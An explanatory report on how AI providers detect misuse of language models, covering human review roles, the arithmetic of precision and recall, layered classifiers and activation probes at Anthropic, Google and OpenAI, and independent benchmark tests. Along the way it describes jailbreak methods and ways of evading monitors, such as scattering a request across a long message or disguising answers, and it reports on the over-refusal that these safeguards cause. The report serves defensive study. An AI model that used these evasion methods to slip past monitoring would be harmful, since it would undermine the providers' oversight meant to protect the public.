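# Automated monitoring of malicious AI requests and whether human reviewers can keep pace

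## How misuse of language models is monitored and where people come in

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code and other output in response to written requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two widely used examples. The companies that run these models, called providers, forbid certain uses and inspect traffic for violations. Misuse here means that a person uses a model to do or prepare harm that the provider's rules forbid. A monitor is any automated system that looks for misuse. People write the rules that monitors apply, review some of what monitors find, and settle some of the resulting disputes.

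All of this works only if the provider's own servers handle the request. If someone downloads a model with public parameters and runs it on a private computer, the provider cannot see the requests.

### What providers look for

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists uses the company may prohibit, including threats, harassment, terrorism, violence, weapons development, illicit activity, the destruction of property or systems, and attempts to get around its safeguards. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) adds scams. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) raises overlapping concerns, mentioning malicious code, spam, fraudulent content and automated influence operations.

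Four kinds of misuse matter most here, each illustrated with an invented example. In a weapons case, someone might ask for the steps to make a nerve agent. In a hacking case, someone might ask for a program that locks a company's files until the company pays. In a fraud case, someone might ask for two hundred versions of a text message that pretends to be from a bank. In a case of planned violence, a man might write that a former manager ruined his life, then ask when the manager's office building is busiest and how to get a gun past the front desk.

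Most of these requests resemble harmless ones. Security testers write attack code for clients who hired them, banks train their staff on fake scam messages, and novelists ask how a character could get a gun past a front desk. OpenAI acknowledges that the line between benign and harmful use "can be subtle", and it wants ChatGPT to keep answering factual, historical and educational questions about violence. Much of the difficulty in monitoring comes from having to estimate what a person intends from what they typed.

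### The path of one request

The first obstacle for the man with the grudge is the model itself. Developers train models to refuse by showing them examples of good refusals, then rewarding the answers that people, or other models applying written principles, rate more highly. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, cautions that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. A user who rewords a request or breaks it into steps may still get an answer. A wording or structure that works in this way is called a jailbreak. Training harder against jailbreaks can make a model so cautious that it refuses ordinary medical questions. A well-trained model would refuse the man's question about the gun, but it might well answer the one about busy hours if he asked it on its own.

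Meanwhile, monitors screen the user's message together with the model's reply. Many monitors are classifiers, which are programs, often language models themselves, that score how likely text is to belong to a forbidden category. Anthropic can run several at once during a conversation, each checking for one type of harm. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also mentions blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Some monitors process the conversation history as well as the latest message. That matters here because a question about busy hours is alarming only alongside what the man wrote about his manager.

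If the score passes the provider's threshold, the monitor flags the exchange or account as possible misuse. Some responses can then happen automatically, without anyone at the company knowing about the case. Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the text a provider places before the conversation, to steer Claude away from writing spam or malware. In a narrow set of cases, it stops Claude from responding at all. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that ChatGPT conversations fixated on violence can now also end abruptly, and that teenagers will lose access to practical details about weapons even when they show no violent intent.

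In its April 2026 statement, OpenAI describes trained personnel who assess a flagged account or conversation in context, reading the surrounding messages and looking for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find a violation, or escalate the case for closer study. The statement suggests that a person assesses every flag, but in the moderation policy it updated six days later, OpenAI says only that its team "may review flagged content". Neither document gives the share of flags that a person reviews. Frontier Model Forum describes a narrower arrangement at Microsoft, where authorised employees look at flagged content when the classifier's confidence is too low or the context is complex. Any very large service probably has to work more like this, but the companies publish too little to confirm it.

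If the reviewer (the person who examines flagged material or an appeal and decides what to do) finds a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic lists warnings and suspensions as well as termination, and it can also switch off a single tool. Before releasing a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found in tests that it could help spammers, so the company built a way to disable it for accounts showing signs of misuse.

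The man can appeal by writing to OpenAI, which may reconsider and reverse its decision in light of anything he adds. Most cases end there. When a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates in more depth, using structured criteria, and notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. The user need not have specified a target, a method and a time. Rijo reports more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison.

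Some cases start with a report from another user, a tip from an outside partner, or offline monitoring (the provider's analysis of stored exchanges) rather than with a classifier. These cases join the path at the account stage, after the model has already answered.

### The jobs people do

Reviewing flags is the job that most people picture, but there are four others, and they come under different kinds of strain.

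At Anthropic, the Safeguards team writes the rules on misuse, considering physical, psychological, economic and societal harm as well as harm to individual autonomy. Anthropic then has outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety test the model with difficult prompts to find where the policy and the model's behaviour fall short. It uses their findings in its policies, model training and detection systems.

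Other people label pieces of text as acceptable or unacceptable, and developers use the labels to train or test a model. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes human trainers who review Claude's responses during training and reinforce the better ones. Models now do much of this work too. In Anthropic's safety tests, models grade Claude's answers and people check the grades. The Frontier Model Forum describes classifiers that learn from synthetic examples, which a model generates from a written account of what is permitted and what is restricted. Human judgement still shapes such a classifier, but more through the rules than through individual decisions.

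Human reviewers examine individual flagged cases. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that the company routes the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to "a small team" that can ban accounts. The Frontier Model Forum argues that people may be harder to fool than a classifier and better at judging the grey areas of a policy, but it also calls manual review slow, hard to scale and a risk to privacy, since employees read what users typed.

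Investigators follow groups of accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how they find suspicious activity, reconstruct what the people behind it were doing, identify them where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the defences, and share the findings with governments and other partners when relevant. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) recounts an inquiry that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts originating in Russia, a supposed expert institute based in Israel, a website of copied academic work, and an index of national "sovereignty" favourable to Russia. A reviewer who saw only one of those posts would have had very little evidence to work with.

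The last of the five jobs is hearing appeals, the only one that begins when someone claims the system made a mistake.

### Approving, supervising and auditing

Companies often write that they combine automated systems with human review. The phrase covers three quite different positions.

An approver must agree to a decision before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human in the loop. OpenAI's small team comes close to this when it decides whether to ban someone who seems to be planning an attack. A supervisor, or human on the loop, watches the system act by itself and can stop it or change its settings. An auditor reviews a sample of decisions, or disputed ones, after they have taken effect.

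Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older, undated statement, describes a process with elements of both supervising and auditing. Rules and thresholds trigger automatic actions, and staff keep adjusting the thresholds. Staff also audit the classifiers to make sure they sort harmful content correctly, and staff decide edge cases that warrant more scrutiny.

A backlog does different damage depending on the reviewer's role. If an approver is busy, the action waits, and a dangerous user keeps his access in the meantime. If a supervisor is busy, the machine acts anyway. If an auditor is busy, wrong decisions stand and more of them accumulate. A provider can therefore shorten a queue by turning its approvers into auditors, which would keep the same number of people employed but give them less control over any single decision.

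### Four measures of accuracy

How much work reaches human reviewers, and how much of it is worth their time, depends on the monitor's errors. As an invented example, suppose a monitor screens 1,000 exchanges, of which 20 are real misuse.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are real misuse before any screening: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
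- Recall is the share of real misuse that the monitor catches: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor wrongly flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misuse: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

It is easy to confuse the false positive rate with precision. This monitor wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in twenty, and yet three out of four flags on a reviewer's screen are false alarms, because harmless exchanges outnumber the others so heavily. The three other measures fix the precision:

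precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If misuse were ten times rarer, at 0.2%, there would again be 20 cases in 10,000 exchanges, and the same monitor would again catch 16. But it would also flag 499 of the 9,980 harmless exchanges, so its precision would fall to about 3%.

The percentage of correct decisions would not show any of this. The monitor in the table is right 94.7% of the time, which is less than the 98% a monitor would get by never flagging anything.

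If providers lower the threshold for flagging an exchange, they catch more misuse but also flag more harmless exchanges. The Frontier Model Forum considers this trade-off inherent to detection, but hopes that better methods, such as combining several detectors, will reduce it.

### Two questions about the people

In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each user sent only one message a week, which is surely far too low, and a monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless messages, it would produce about 1.2 million false alarms every week. Anthropic describes classifiers that must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

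Both OpenAI and its critics describe the staff handling this volume as small. The introduction to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* refers to "a tiny group" that has millions of ChatGPT messages to search through and cannot keep up. Whether people can keep pace depends partly on how many flags arrive, how many a person can handle properly, and whether decisions come soon enough to matter.

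The other question is whether people can still judge the monitor that selects their cases. Hiring more reviewers would help with the first problem but might do little for this one. A reviewer who opened all 65 flags in the table and judged them correctly would learn the monitor's precision but not its recall, because the four missed cases are among the 935 exchanges that raised no flag. To find them, someone would have to read unflagged conversations, of which roughly one in 234 is misuse, and recognise the misuse without a flag to guide them.

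## Classifiers that screen each exchange as it happens

Offline monitoring happens after the user has received the answer, so it cannot stop someone from getting instructions for making a nerve agent. To block the answer, a provider has to score every user's exchanges while the model is still writing, at a price it can afford. Anthropic has described two generations of such a system in detail, one from early 2025 and the other from January 2026. Both cover only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

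### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a plain-language document listing what the classifier should block and allow. In their chemical-weapons version, the forbidden list covers acquiring, making, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, as well as evading export controls and suppliers' checks. The much longer permitted list includes school chemistry, cleaning products and gardening advice. It also includes phishing scams, ransomware and assassination plans, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical-weapons requests.

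Next, a language model writes the training examples. Sharma and colleagues use a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't had the usual training to refuse. It writes questions that cover the rules, then harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any accidental refusals. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add harmless text from outside contractors so that the classifier learns what ordinary use looks like. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate a new dataset without first collecting and labeling thousands of real conversations about it.

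Finally, they fine-tune language models on these examples, which means training an existing model further on one narrow task. The early 2025 system had two of these models, an input classifier for the user's message and an output classifier for the model's reply.

### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

The output classifier updates its score after every token, estimating from the text so far how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. A hypothetical reply might score 0.02 while describing the history of a nerve agent, 0.3 after naming an ingredient, and 0.9 when it starts to give quantities and temperatures. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would stop the reply at that point, and the user would see only the earlier text.

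Each training example has only one label, for the whole reply, so training penalises the classifier at every token for straying from that label. But in use, a reply is stopped for good once the score crosses the threshold, however innocent the rest would have been. Because the highest score decides the outcome, Sharma and colleagues gradually shift the penalty during training from the score at each token to the highest score up to that token.

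They chose the thresholds by testing many combinations for the two classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

Even when the classifier stops a reply partway through, the user may already have received harmful text. To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They cut off each reply blocked by the output classifier at the token where the score first crossed the threshold, then had a language model judge the text up to that point. The model judged 117 of these fragments harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. The software around the classifier can also fail. In one round of testing, a bug let people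 receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which at first looked like a successful jailbreak.

### What the first version stopped, and what it cost

Anthropic tested a prototype by red teaming, which means inviting people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, 183 active participants failed to find one. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which was too much for a practical product.

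The researchers then built a more practical version with a fuller list of permitted topics, new thresholds and a smaller underlying model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the most often quoted results. Of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, 86% worked on the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers in place. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from ordinary traffic, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 extra refusals and too few to rule out chance.

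Sharma and colleagues estimated from a sample of real traffic that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input, which included documents, code and earlier turns of the conversation, and only 600 tokens of output. Most of the added cost therefore comes from screening input, and a provider who wants cheaper monitoring has to reduce that part first. A smaller classifier would save money, but in the team's experiments larger classifiers caught more attacks.

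The 4.4% is also an average over attacks that a machine wrote in advance, whereas a person can keep adjusting an attack until it works. In February 2025 Anthropic put the system online for a week and challenged the public to break it. It held for five days before four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was harder on the classifiers than real use would be, because an automatic grader told attackers whether their answers were good enough and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the test. Still, 339 people with some success at jailbreaking needed only about 3,700 hours between them to break the system.

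### Judging the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural weakness that further attacks on this design exposed. Some attackers scattered a request across harmless-looking pieces of a long message. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only next to the question. The output classifier did not receive the question, so a disguised answer could pass as harmless.

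Disguising an exchange makes it harder to monitor, but it also makes the model worse at science. When the researchers applied two disguise methods to ordinary science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two methods is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the user's message and then keeps scoring the message and reply together as the reply grows. The existing input classifier did this well without special training. In red teaming, people found serious vulnerabilities about half as often. But screening took 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to process the replies as well.

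### Running the expensive classifier only on suspicious exchanges

To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues turned to a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. The average cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first classifier, c₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the share of exchanges that go on to the second.

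In their first cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, less than half the cost of running the large classifier on everything. The first classifier can have a low threshold because a harmless exchange that it flags only goes to a second check. But it must catch nearly all the misuse, since whatever it passes gets no further check.

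The first classifier accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or about 77%, so escalating fewer exchanges would reduce the total only a little. A large reduction had to come from making the first classifier use almost no compute.

### Reading the model's own activations

When a language model processes a token, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. It normally uses them to produce the next token and then discards them. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

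score = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The a's are activations, the w's are weights, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. Training sets the weights and b. As a toy example, suppose the three activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 1.2, 0.4 and −1, and b is −1. The total is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.62. If the first activation were 4 instead of 2, the total would be 2.9 and the score 0.95.

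Probes need little extra computation because the guarded model has already produced the activations they read. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to work during a reply takes some care, again because each label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges can share the same innocent opening and then diverge, one into a weapons recipe and the other into a safety lecture. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the opening, since half the examples that begin that way are labelled harmful. The researchers instead give most weight to the tokens where the probe's score is highest. Training then penalises the probe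 very little for low scores on the opening but heavily for a confident false alarm. They also average the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd word cannot end a reply.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe almost matched a dedicated classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two worked best together. A probe and a text classifier tend to make different mistakes, so one often catches an attack that the other misses. Combining two text classifiers of different sizes helped less because their mistakes overlap much more.

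The final system puts these parts together. A linear probe scores every exchange, and those above a threshold go to the Haiku-based classifier. The system then blends the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. With c₁ close to zero, the formula gives

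cost ≈ 0 + 0.055 × c₂ = 0.055 c₂

compared with 0.43 c₂ for the earlier cascade. That is about an eightfold saving, which agrees with what the researchers report. (The formula assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. If suspicious ones run longer, the true cost is somewhat higher.) In relation to the guarded model itself, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, down from 23.7% for the first version.

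### The four designs compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare the designs on compute, serious vulnerabilities and refusals. They count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Compute for screening (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
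| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The compute column is the most convincing, because a fall from 100 to 3.5 is far too large to be measurement error. The change in design, newer models and better engineering all contributed to the fall.

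The evidence on vulnerabilities is weaker. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000, and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities. If discoveries were independent, chance alone would produce one or none about one time in nine. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the researchers changed the guarded model, the rewards and half of the forbidden questions between rounds. The final system is probably at least as hard to break as the first and uses a small fraction of the computation, but the data cannot establish that it is nearly four times harder to break. A reward programme can also miss universal jailbreaks. No participant found one that drew fully detailed answers from the cascade of two text classifiers, but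 experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Why the refusal figures do not match

Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in the table, the early 2025 design refuses only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about 32%.

The 2026 paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the two baselines measure different things. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations, with the chemical-weapons rules and fairly permissive limits on false alarms. The 0.073% is the share of individual queries refused on live traffic by a rebuilt version of the system, with rules for all four kinds of weapon and thresholds that the researchers had set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. A conversation usually contains several queries, any of which might trigger a refusal, so the same classifier would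 have a higher refusal rate per conversation than per query. The small sample also adds noise to the 0.38% figure.

It would be a mistake to read either baseline as a fixed property of the design.

Researchers choose a refusal rate when they set the thresholds. The final system's refusal rate in the table is 0.050%, slightly higher than the 0.038% and 0.036% of the two designs before it. How many of those refusals affect harmless users depends on the base rate.

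### Two ways of reusing the model's computation

An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared probes with another method that needs little extra computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a copy of the guarded model's last layer to recognise requests about biological weapons. This classifier shared all the earlier layers with the model, so it added only about one layer of computation. It performed about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the guarded model's size. The best probes performed only about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, but they added almost no computation.

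Whether the probe or the retrained layer makes the better first stage depends on how much compute is available. The researchers keep the real compute figures confidential and use illustrative ones: 0.1% of the guarded model's compute for a probe, 4.25% for the retrained layer and 100% for the large second classifier. If the provider limits the total to 5%, the cascade formula shows that a probe leaves enough compute to escalate 4.9% of prompts, while the retrained layer leaves enough for only 0.75%. With a limit that tight, the probe worked better as the first stage, despite being the weaker classifier.

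Sometimes a cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the first stage removed harmless prompts that the large one would have flagged. The researchers warn against relying on this, because an attacker who finds a reliable way past the weak first stage avoids the strong one. They had not tested their classifiers against such attackers.

### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

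In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) applied probes to hacking requests sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hacking requests are harder to screen for than requests about nerve agents, because requests to attack a system look much like requests to defend one, and both look like ordinary programming. The study covers users' messages but not the model's replies.

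The paper's main finding concerns how probes handle long prompts. A probe scores each token, and those scores must be combined into a single verdict. The obvious method is to average them. But the long test prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens, most of it harmless code, so a malicious request of a few dozen tokens barely changed the average score. A linear probe with averaging missed 99% of the attacks in these prompts. Using the highest score instead can cause false alarms, because a few of the 900,000 tokens will score high by chance. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

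The probe the researchers selected takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. A real request for help with an attack should raise the score for several tokens in a row, which is similar to the reasoning behind Anthropic's 16-token smoothing. Kramár and colleagues found that training an existing type of probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive.

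Unlike Anthropic's cascade, theirs has two thresholds, so the probe can flag a prompt by itself instead of only triggering a second check. The system treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless, flags those above the upper one immediately, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a large language model. A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which by the formula means that Flash handled about 2% of prompts. However, the margins of error are wide, and the exact ranking could easily change.

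Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text, because an attacker has little control over a model's internal activations. Google's results support this only in part. The selected probe missed 2.4% of jailbreaks that apply a known, mechanical change to the wording, while Flash missed 8.7%. But when another model had rewritten the attacks to hide the request in a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. The probe's overall score is still close to Flash's, partly because a false alarm on ordinary traffic is weighted ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting is sensible for a service with very little misuse, but it can mask a large weakness against the few people who make an effort to evade detection.

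These error rates cannot be compared with the much lower ones in Anthropic's table, which are fractions of a percent, because Google measured its probes on deliberately difficult test sets and Anthropic's refusal rates describe everyday traffic. Kramár and colleagues' findings have informed probes that now run in Google's public Gemini services.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning model

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks for a subject rather than for signs of harm. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that the company put a reasoning monitor on its o3 and o4-mini models to block help with chemical and biological threats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later form of the system. Fast classifiers, some working on text and some on activations, check whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry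 or on cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, the conversation goes to a "safety reasoner", a model that identifies the threat category of a reply and blocks the reply if the category is high-risk. OpenAI likens this model to gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety classifier it has released for others to run.

A topic filter probably has a larger f than a harm filter, because it escalates a student's homework on viruses along with everything else about viruses. On a coding product, a large share of the traffic may touch on security. But to evade the filter, an attacker has to hide the whole subject of the conversation, which is harder than hiding a motive. OpenAI does not publish the share it escalates, so outsiders cannot work out its costs as they can Anthropic's.

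For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers to catch harmful replies earlier. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses delivery of the reply during a separate check, then either blocks it or lets it continue. A false alarm therefore causes a short wait instead of a refusal. However, activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each one, whereas a text classifier is much easier to move to a new model.

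The monitor blocks some assistance that the model's own training would allow, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. OpenAI runs separate programmes through which vetted researchers can get that help. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the model with its safeguards in place. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. The test counts the model's own refusals together with the monitor's blocks, so it cannot show how much of either change came from the classifiers.

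## How accurate the screening is

SecureBio chose the requests for its test of GPT-6 Astra, so it could count how many of the bad ones got through. Nobody can do that for everyday requests, because a provider has no list of the misuse its monitor missed. Published accuracy claims are instead based on benchmark scores, paid red teaming, refusal rates on real traffic and confirmed cases.

### What each kind of evidence can show

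A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The labels let testers calculate a monitor's recall and false positive rate, and compare many monitors on the same prompts. But the results hold only for prompts like those in the set, and a determined person will keep rewording a request until it works.

Paid red teaming comes closer to that situation, since it gives some idea of how much skilled effort it takes to beat a system. Anthropic's red teamers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the cascade that starts with a probe. This is not the rate at which the cascade misses attacks, because many of the attempts were probably steps towards a working method, and whoever finds such a method can use it repeatedly.

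The 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for the same cascade comes from a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score live user traffic in the background. Almost all of that traffic is harmless, so the refusal rate is a good estimate of the false positive rate, but it provides almost no information about recall.

Confirmed cases show that some misuse happens and that someone caught it, but even these labels can be doubtful. In one of the most serious examples, Anthropic blocked scientists whose work could have supported weapons development, as CBS News reports in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. If the company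 cannot settle that after an investigation, it cannot be sure whether to count these cases as successes or false alarms.

### Why almost all flags can be false

Suppose a provider handles 100 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, although the 0.05% rate matches Anthropic's refusal rate.

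Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged exchange is misuse (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(misuse | flag) = P(flag | misuse) × P(misuse) ÷ P(flag)

A flag can come from a harmful exchange or a harmless one, so

P(flag) = P(flag | misuse) × P(misuse) + P(flag | harmless) × P(harmless)

P(flag | misuse) is the recall, P(flag | harmless) is the false positive rate, and P(misuse) is the base rate, here one in a million. Putting the second line into the first gives the precision formula from earlier:

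precision = (0.95 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.0005 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0019

The monitor flags 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones, so about 0.2% of the exchanges it flags are harmful. A reviewer would open more than 500 flagged exchanges for each harmful one.

Better recall would barely improve precision, which would still be 0.2% if the monitor caught all 100. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million, roughly 500 times lower than it is now. Precision depends just as much on the base rate. The assumed base rate of one in a million may be too high for nerve agents and is probably far too low for fraud. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the same monitor would have a precision of about 16%.

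The example also shows why a refusal rate cannot measure recall. This monitor flags 0.0501% of all traffic, and it would still flag 0.0500% if it missed all 100 harmful exchanges.

A provider could try to measure recall by having people read a random sample of unflagged exchanges. But the five that the monitor missed are among almost 100 million, or about one in 20 million. Reading a million unflagged exchanges would be an enormous job, and reviewers would have about a 5% chance of finding even one of the five. Finding none would prove little, because if recall were only 50%, a sample that size would still contain no missed exchanges about 61% of the time.

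### What a second stage adds

Now suppose every flag goes to a second classifier, which keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All exchanges | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| After the first stage | 95 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| After the second stage | about 90 | about 500 | 15% |

The provider misses about five more real cases, but the number of exchanges to review falls from 50,000 to about 590. A small team can manage that many, and about one in seven is a real case.

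The precision estimate depends mostly on the 1% figure, which is easy to get wrong. It has to apply to harmless exchanges that the first stage has already flagged, and these are mostly difficult cases, such as a virology student's homework. A classifier that keeps 1% of ordinary harmless traffic might well keep 10% of these. That would leave about 5,000 false flags and lower precision to 1.8%.

The calculation also assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If each stage on its own would miss the same five harmful exchanges, the second stage would keep all 95 that reach it, but adding more stages that miss the same five would never recover them.

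The damage from shared mistakes is clearer if the provider runs both classifiers on all traffic and acts when either one raises a flag. Out of 100 harmful exchanges, they would miss an average of 0.05 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.25 if their mistakes were unrelated, but five, or twenty times as many, if they made the same mistakes. An attacker who discovers the blind spot can also send everything through it, and then the 95% detection rate no longer applies to that attacker. This is a good reason to combine classifiers that work differently, as Anthropic's cascade does with its probe and text classifier.

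### Independent tests of misuse detectors

Most of the figures so far come from the companies that built the monitors. Outsiders have mainly tested products that a business can buy or download to use with a model, because the large providers do not give them access to in-house monitors.

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) ran BELLS, one of the first broad comparisons of screening systems, at a French AI safety centre and reported it in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. They collected 990 plain prompts, split evenly between harmless, borderline and harmful and covering 11 types of harm, then used known jailbreak methods to make more than 5,000 disguised versions. Five specialised products and six general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the prompts. The general models received little more than an instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

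GPT-4 did best overall, catching about 87% of both the plain and the disguised harmful prompts and flagging 1.5% of the harmless ones. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, caught 86% of the plain prompts but wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless ones. It was built around GPT-3.5, an older general model. LLM Guard caught 80% of the disguised prompts but only 0.2% of the plain ones, apparently because it had learned to recognise jailbreaks but not dangerous requests. (The headings in the paper's main results table swap these two figures, but its breakdown by type of harm and its discussion both contradict the headings.)

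The overall BELLS score hides some of this because half of it depends on avoiding false alarms. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 0.5 out of 1, and LLM Guard scored 0.70. The comparison also put LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard at a disadvantage by scoring them on plain harmful requests, although the researchers treat both as specialists in detecting jailbreaks and similar attacks. In a post about the study, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the researchers reply that a filter in real use has to cope with all kinds of threats. They also concede that vendors may tune products to miss more threats because false alarms drive customers away.

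Another reason to have a separate monitor is that general models often answered questions that they classified as harmful when asked about them separately. Mariaccia and colleagues found a mismatch between verdict and behaviour on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large.

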